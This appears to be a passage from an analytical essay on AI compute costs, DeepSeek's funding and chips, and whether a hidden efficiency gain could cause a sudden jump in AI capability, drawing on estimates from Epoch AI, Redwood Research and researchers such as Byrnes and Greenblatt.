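| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 |

V4.1 Flash's biggest advantage is in reused input, the text that an agent reads again at each step. An agent that makes 100 requests with 500,000 tokens of background material rereads 50 million tokens. That costs $0.15 with V4.1 Flash outside peak hours, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's small cache makes this price possible, though some of the difference is probably profit margin. V4.1 Flash beat both American models on some benchmarks, but Franzen says early outside evidence suggests good value for money more than a clear lead in intelligence.

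American labs were cutting prices too. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 73% less than GPT-5.4 mini did in spring, for both input and output. It matched V4.1 Flash's peak-hour price for output and was cheaper for input. One version of Meta's Muse Spark undercut both, at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output. Without a test of these models at equal quality, nobody can say exactly which lab was cheapest, but DeepSeek was not generally 10x cheaper than its American rivals.

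Kimi K3, one of the Chinese models closest to the American frontier in mid-2026, cost only 25% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had moved closer to the frontier with a much larger model, and large models are expensive to run.

### Huawei chips and rented Nvidia chips

Chinese labs kept looking for more chips at home and abroad, which suggests that better methods could not replace compute.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the newer Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Training a model is harder to move to new chips than running it for users, because training requires more calculation and more communication between chips. In June, a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutes announced that it had completed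 V4 Pro's post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) reported this in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, based on a Shenzhen government social media post that did not list DeepSeek among the participants.

That experiment shows that Ascend chips can update every parameter of a very large model. It provides little evidence about whether they can train one from scratch, which usually takes far more compute. For V3 and R1, everything after the base model took only about 5% of the combined chip-hours. DeepSeek's next model may be a more demanding test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek intends to train V5 on Huawei's chips.

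Chinese labs had also been using Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

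Such a delay would matter even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose Moonshot releases a model that is four months behind the frontier. Its lag would grow to ten months by the next release if that came six months later, and to 16 months if it took a year. Moonshot evidently doesn't expect to make up for lost chips with better methods, at least not quickly, though the report is second-hand.

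### DeepSeek raises money

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in 2024 that money wasn't the problem, but in June 2026 the company took its first outside investment. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, citing unnamed sources, that it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang provided around 20 billion yuan of that, which helped him keep control. The deal valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion).

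A second, larger round followed in October. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek had completed it at nearly twice the original target. The company had not published the details by late November, but official records confirm that a round took place. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in those records. The exact sums still come only from unnamed sources.

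The two rounds total about $22 billion. At DeepSeek's rate of spending in the first seven months of 2026, that would last more than 70 years, so the company must be planning to spend far more. The October money is for training models, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which also mentions earlier reports of a large DeepSeek data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia.

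DeepSeek's efficiency could still be useful even though the lab raised so much money, because a lab twice as efficient as its rivals gets twice as much from every extra dollar it spends on chips. That gives an efficient lab more reason to raise capital and probably makes investors more willing to provide it. But if cheap methods alone could have taken DeepSeek to the frontier, it could have kept funding them from High-Flyer's profits.

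## Could a hidden efficiency gain cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

DeepSeek's methods didn't take it to the frontier, but a lab with far more chips might get more out of them. Amodei expected American labs to adopt any of these methods they didn't already have and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. If a rich lab adopts a large overlooked gain all at once, its next model could be much better than anyone expects. Christiano's argument for gradual progress implies this should be rare, while Yudkowsky's argument easily allows for it.

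### A rich lab adopts a 5x multiplier

Suppose that a lab with a frontier-scale budget learns of a method with a compute multiplier of 5x. It spends as much as before, so it has five times the effective compute it would otherwise have had. The formula for converting a lag into compute also works here. With effective compute growing by a factor of G a year, a multiplier of m is worth this many months of normal progress:

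12 × ln m / ln G

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1x a year. Rounding that to 4x and multiplying it by software progress gives a G of 12 if software progress is 3x a year, and 40 if it is 10x a year.

| Multiplier | Months of progress if G is 12 | Months of progress if G is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 5x | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 10x | 11.1 | 7.5 |
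| 100x | 22.2 | 15.0 |

The 5x gain equals about eight months of progress at the slower pace and five at the faster one. CAISI measured an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4, so rivals and customers would notice a jump of that size. The gain would be more surprising if overall progress were slower. If labs stopped adding compute and software improved 3x a year, it would equal almost 18 months of progress.

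In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that 10x more effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a human profession, and also allows three times as many copies of the model to run, each 1.25 times as fast. On that scale, 5x more adds about 0.84 standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, that would raise a model from the level of the 2,700th best person to about the 120th best. The estimate is very rough, and relies partly on exam results, on which GPT-4 was about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5.

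Real models don't always follow such a rule. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model at the time with a solid 10x more effective compute, yet its results looked somewhat disappointing, possibly because OpenAI had not given it good enough reinforcement learning. A lab that suddenly gained 5x more effective compute might also need several months to learn how to use it.

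### How big a jump would break the trend?

An efficiency gain could reasonably count as a sudden jump if it is worth more than a year of normal progress, which means more than 12x at the slower pace or 40x at the faster one. A 5x gain falls well short at either pace, a 10x gain falls slightly short at the slower pace, and a 100x gain clearly exceeds the threshold at both.

Smaller gains would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, a 2x gain would add three or four points and a 5x gain would add six to nine. The 90% confidence interval for o1 is almost three points wide, so a 2x gain could easily go unnoticed. A 5x gain might look like a strong model that came out early.

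Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend at Go. To get ten years ahead when effective compute grows 12x a year, a lab would need a multiplier of 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, which is far more than any plausible saving on today's models.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. *General capability* points out that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, and that the spacing of points on Epoch AI's index depends on modelling assumptions. A break in the trend on only one measure is therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump in capability.

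### Reasoning models brought a gain of about 10x

Labs have already had one gain of roughly this size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models to their pre-training compute, and estimates from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9x as much compute to match o1 on GPQA. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with its predecessor, the estimates range from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Roughly half of that gain came from longer thinking at inference, so it was not purely a saving in training compute.

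The gain was uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit in personal writing and editing.

Overall progress sped up but did not jump. The index rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three measures showed an acceleration, and two separate straight lines fitted those best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview's release. Either that date is imprecise or reasoning models were not the only cause.

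This 10x gain probably produced a bend in the capability trend instead of a sudden jump because labs had used so little compute for reinforcement learning at first. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, so the company was still scaling up the new method one model at a time.

### What would make the jump smaller

A rich lab rarely gets the full multiplier reported in a paper, because the new method overlaps with methods the lab already uses. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements, the total gain was only about two thirds of the sum of the separate gains, measured in logarithms. If a 5x method lost the same share, it would give the lab about 3x, or five months of progress at the slower pace.

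Adopting the method also takes time that engineers would have spent on other work. If it takes them six months, they miss the 1.7x software progress they would otherwise have made at 3x a year, so a 5x method puts the lab only 2.9x ahead of where it would have been. If the lab instead introduces the method in parts over two years, its effective compute grows 27x a year instead of 12x during that time, and then growth returns to normal.

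Some kinds of efficiency gain also have a ceiling. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that engineers can't push a chip beyond 100% of its rated speed. A reply to his post lists large training runs since 2019, nearly all of which used 30% to 55% of their chips' capacity. A lab at 40% could gain at most 2.5x by using its chips fully, so a hidden 10x gain would need another source.

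Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that labs often find 10x gains. Amodei wrote that frontier labs frequently find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. Three 10x gains would multiply to 1,000x, and Byrnes suspects double-counting. For example, if a lab buys more chips, its efficiency may fall from 60% to 40% because the chips are harder to coordinate. Its engineers may then restore it to 60% and call that a 1.5x multiplier, although they have only recovered the efficiency lost by enlarging the cluster.

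Apart from the transformer itself, Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10x since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. He divides the 600x saving like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model himself. Amodei has far more experience, but he has not published a list of his multipliers. If Byrnes is right, there can't be many undiscovered 5x gains in the design of today's models, though some may remain in data.

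### What would make it larger

Several gains could arrive together. A lab that kept two independent 5x methods secret and used both in one model would gain 25x, equivalent to 10 to 16 months of progress. But it would have to hold back the first method until it had the second. A lab that uses methods as it finds them will make steadier progress, even if outsiders see only the final model.

An efficiency gain can also grow with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* concludes that DeepSeek-V3's most important methods work best at large scale, so a richer lab might benefit from them more than DeepSeek did. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer gave a 352x efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels. If nobody had invented the transformer until that year, the first labs to adopt it could have gained more than two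 years of progress at once. Researchers actually invented it in 2017, when the gain was smaller, and the gain grew as labs added compute.

Automated research might uncover many hidden gains in quick succession. Redwood Research's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, which equals more than five years of progress at 12x a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a 100,000-fold software gain in one year only about a 15% chance. He expects a shortage of compute to limit the search and asks why, if these improvements are easy to find, people haven't already found them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that gains which grow with scale can support either side, depending on one's other assumptions.

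### Could a different kind of algorithm be waiting?

Byrnes expects a sudden jump anyway, from outside the current approach. He argued in 2025 that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a more brain-like algorithm will. His best evidence is that the brain's learning algorithm, which must be simple enough for the genome to specify, let humans invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Nobody knows how that algorithm works. Byrnes guesses that an artificial version could be trained to human level and run on a single gaming graphics card, with 1,000 times less compute than the largest language models used in 2022.

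Byrnes thinks spending has not yet produced this algorithm because a good idea can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to discover. One of his examples is the wheeled suitcase. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines and code libraries. If they can make major discoveries themselves, they might find his algorithm sooner.

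Byrnes thinks that getting from the first impressive version of the algorithm he has in mind to superintelligence would take only zero to 30 person-years of research, and two years at most. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but this algorithm would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go, so most of the research would come before it did anything impressive. He also thinks researchers quickly exhausted the easy gains from transformers, and he expects them to do the same with the next approach. Byrnes can therefore accept that AI labs overlook little within the current approach and still expect a sudden jump from a new one.

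Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that people would first build a weaker, less efficient version. They could combine it with language models and run it on the huge clusters that already exist. He expects that someone would use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Programs for chess and Go also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. On this view, even a very different algorithm would continue the existing trend, though it might make the trend much steeper.

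Another commenter added that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they evolved. A third objected that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will exist, but expects them to look unimpressive next to language models, so few people would invest in them. The main question is therefore whether an early version would do something well enough to attract investment.

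The disagreement is also about how much compute the new algorithm would need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that people learn quickly mainly because they already know so much. It describes an experiment in which researchers hid the familiar visual cues in a simple video game, and players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two. It concludes that most ways of matching human learning would take more compute than today's models use. Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much calculation the brain does. He added that deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else despite receiving far less sensory data. The question remains open because nobody has built the algorithm.

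DeepSeek's record can't settle the question either. All its gains came from improving transformers, the most crowded part of AI research, while Byrnes is talking about ideas few people pursue. Even if we knew whether OpenAI had overlooked latent attention or any of DeepSeek's other improvements, we still wouldn't know whether a completely different algorithm exists.

DeepSeek introduced its methods in a way that fits Greenblatt's picture. It tried both latent attention and GRPO in earlier models before using them in V3 and R1, and it made R1 by adding a new kind of training to an existing model. But Byrnes's algorithm might not be as easy to add to transformers as methods designed for them.

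### Sudden for whom?

Progress can be gradual across the whole field and still look abrupt to people who rarely check on it. If effective compute grows 12x a year, someone who checks monthly sees steps of about 1.2x, while someone who checks yearly sees a 12x step, which is bigger than the hidden 5x gain.

This is roughly what happened in January 2025. Amodei called V3 the real innovation and wrote that Anthropic had noticed it a month before R1 came out. He thought R1 was much less interesting as engineering because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Most of the public had not followed V3 or o1, so they discovered cheap Chinese models and visible reasoning in the same week. R1 seemed sudden to them, although it continued the field's existing progress.

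A single lab can change dramatically without advancing the frontier of AI capability. When Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, for example, it was adopting an approach that other labs already used.

Governments usually know more about AI labs' progress than the public does, but less than the labs themselves. An agency that tests only released models will learn of a hidden efficiency gain at the same time as customers. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek came eight months after R1 was released.

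That delay matters more if labs speed up in private. Globaia reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released. METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. If a lab kept up that pace but released nothing for six months, outsiders would then see a year's worth of progress at the old rate all at once.
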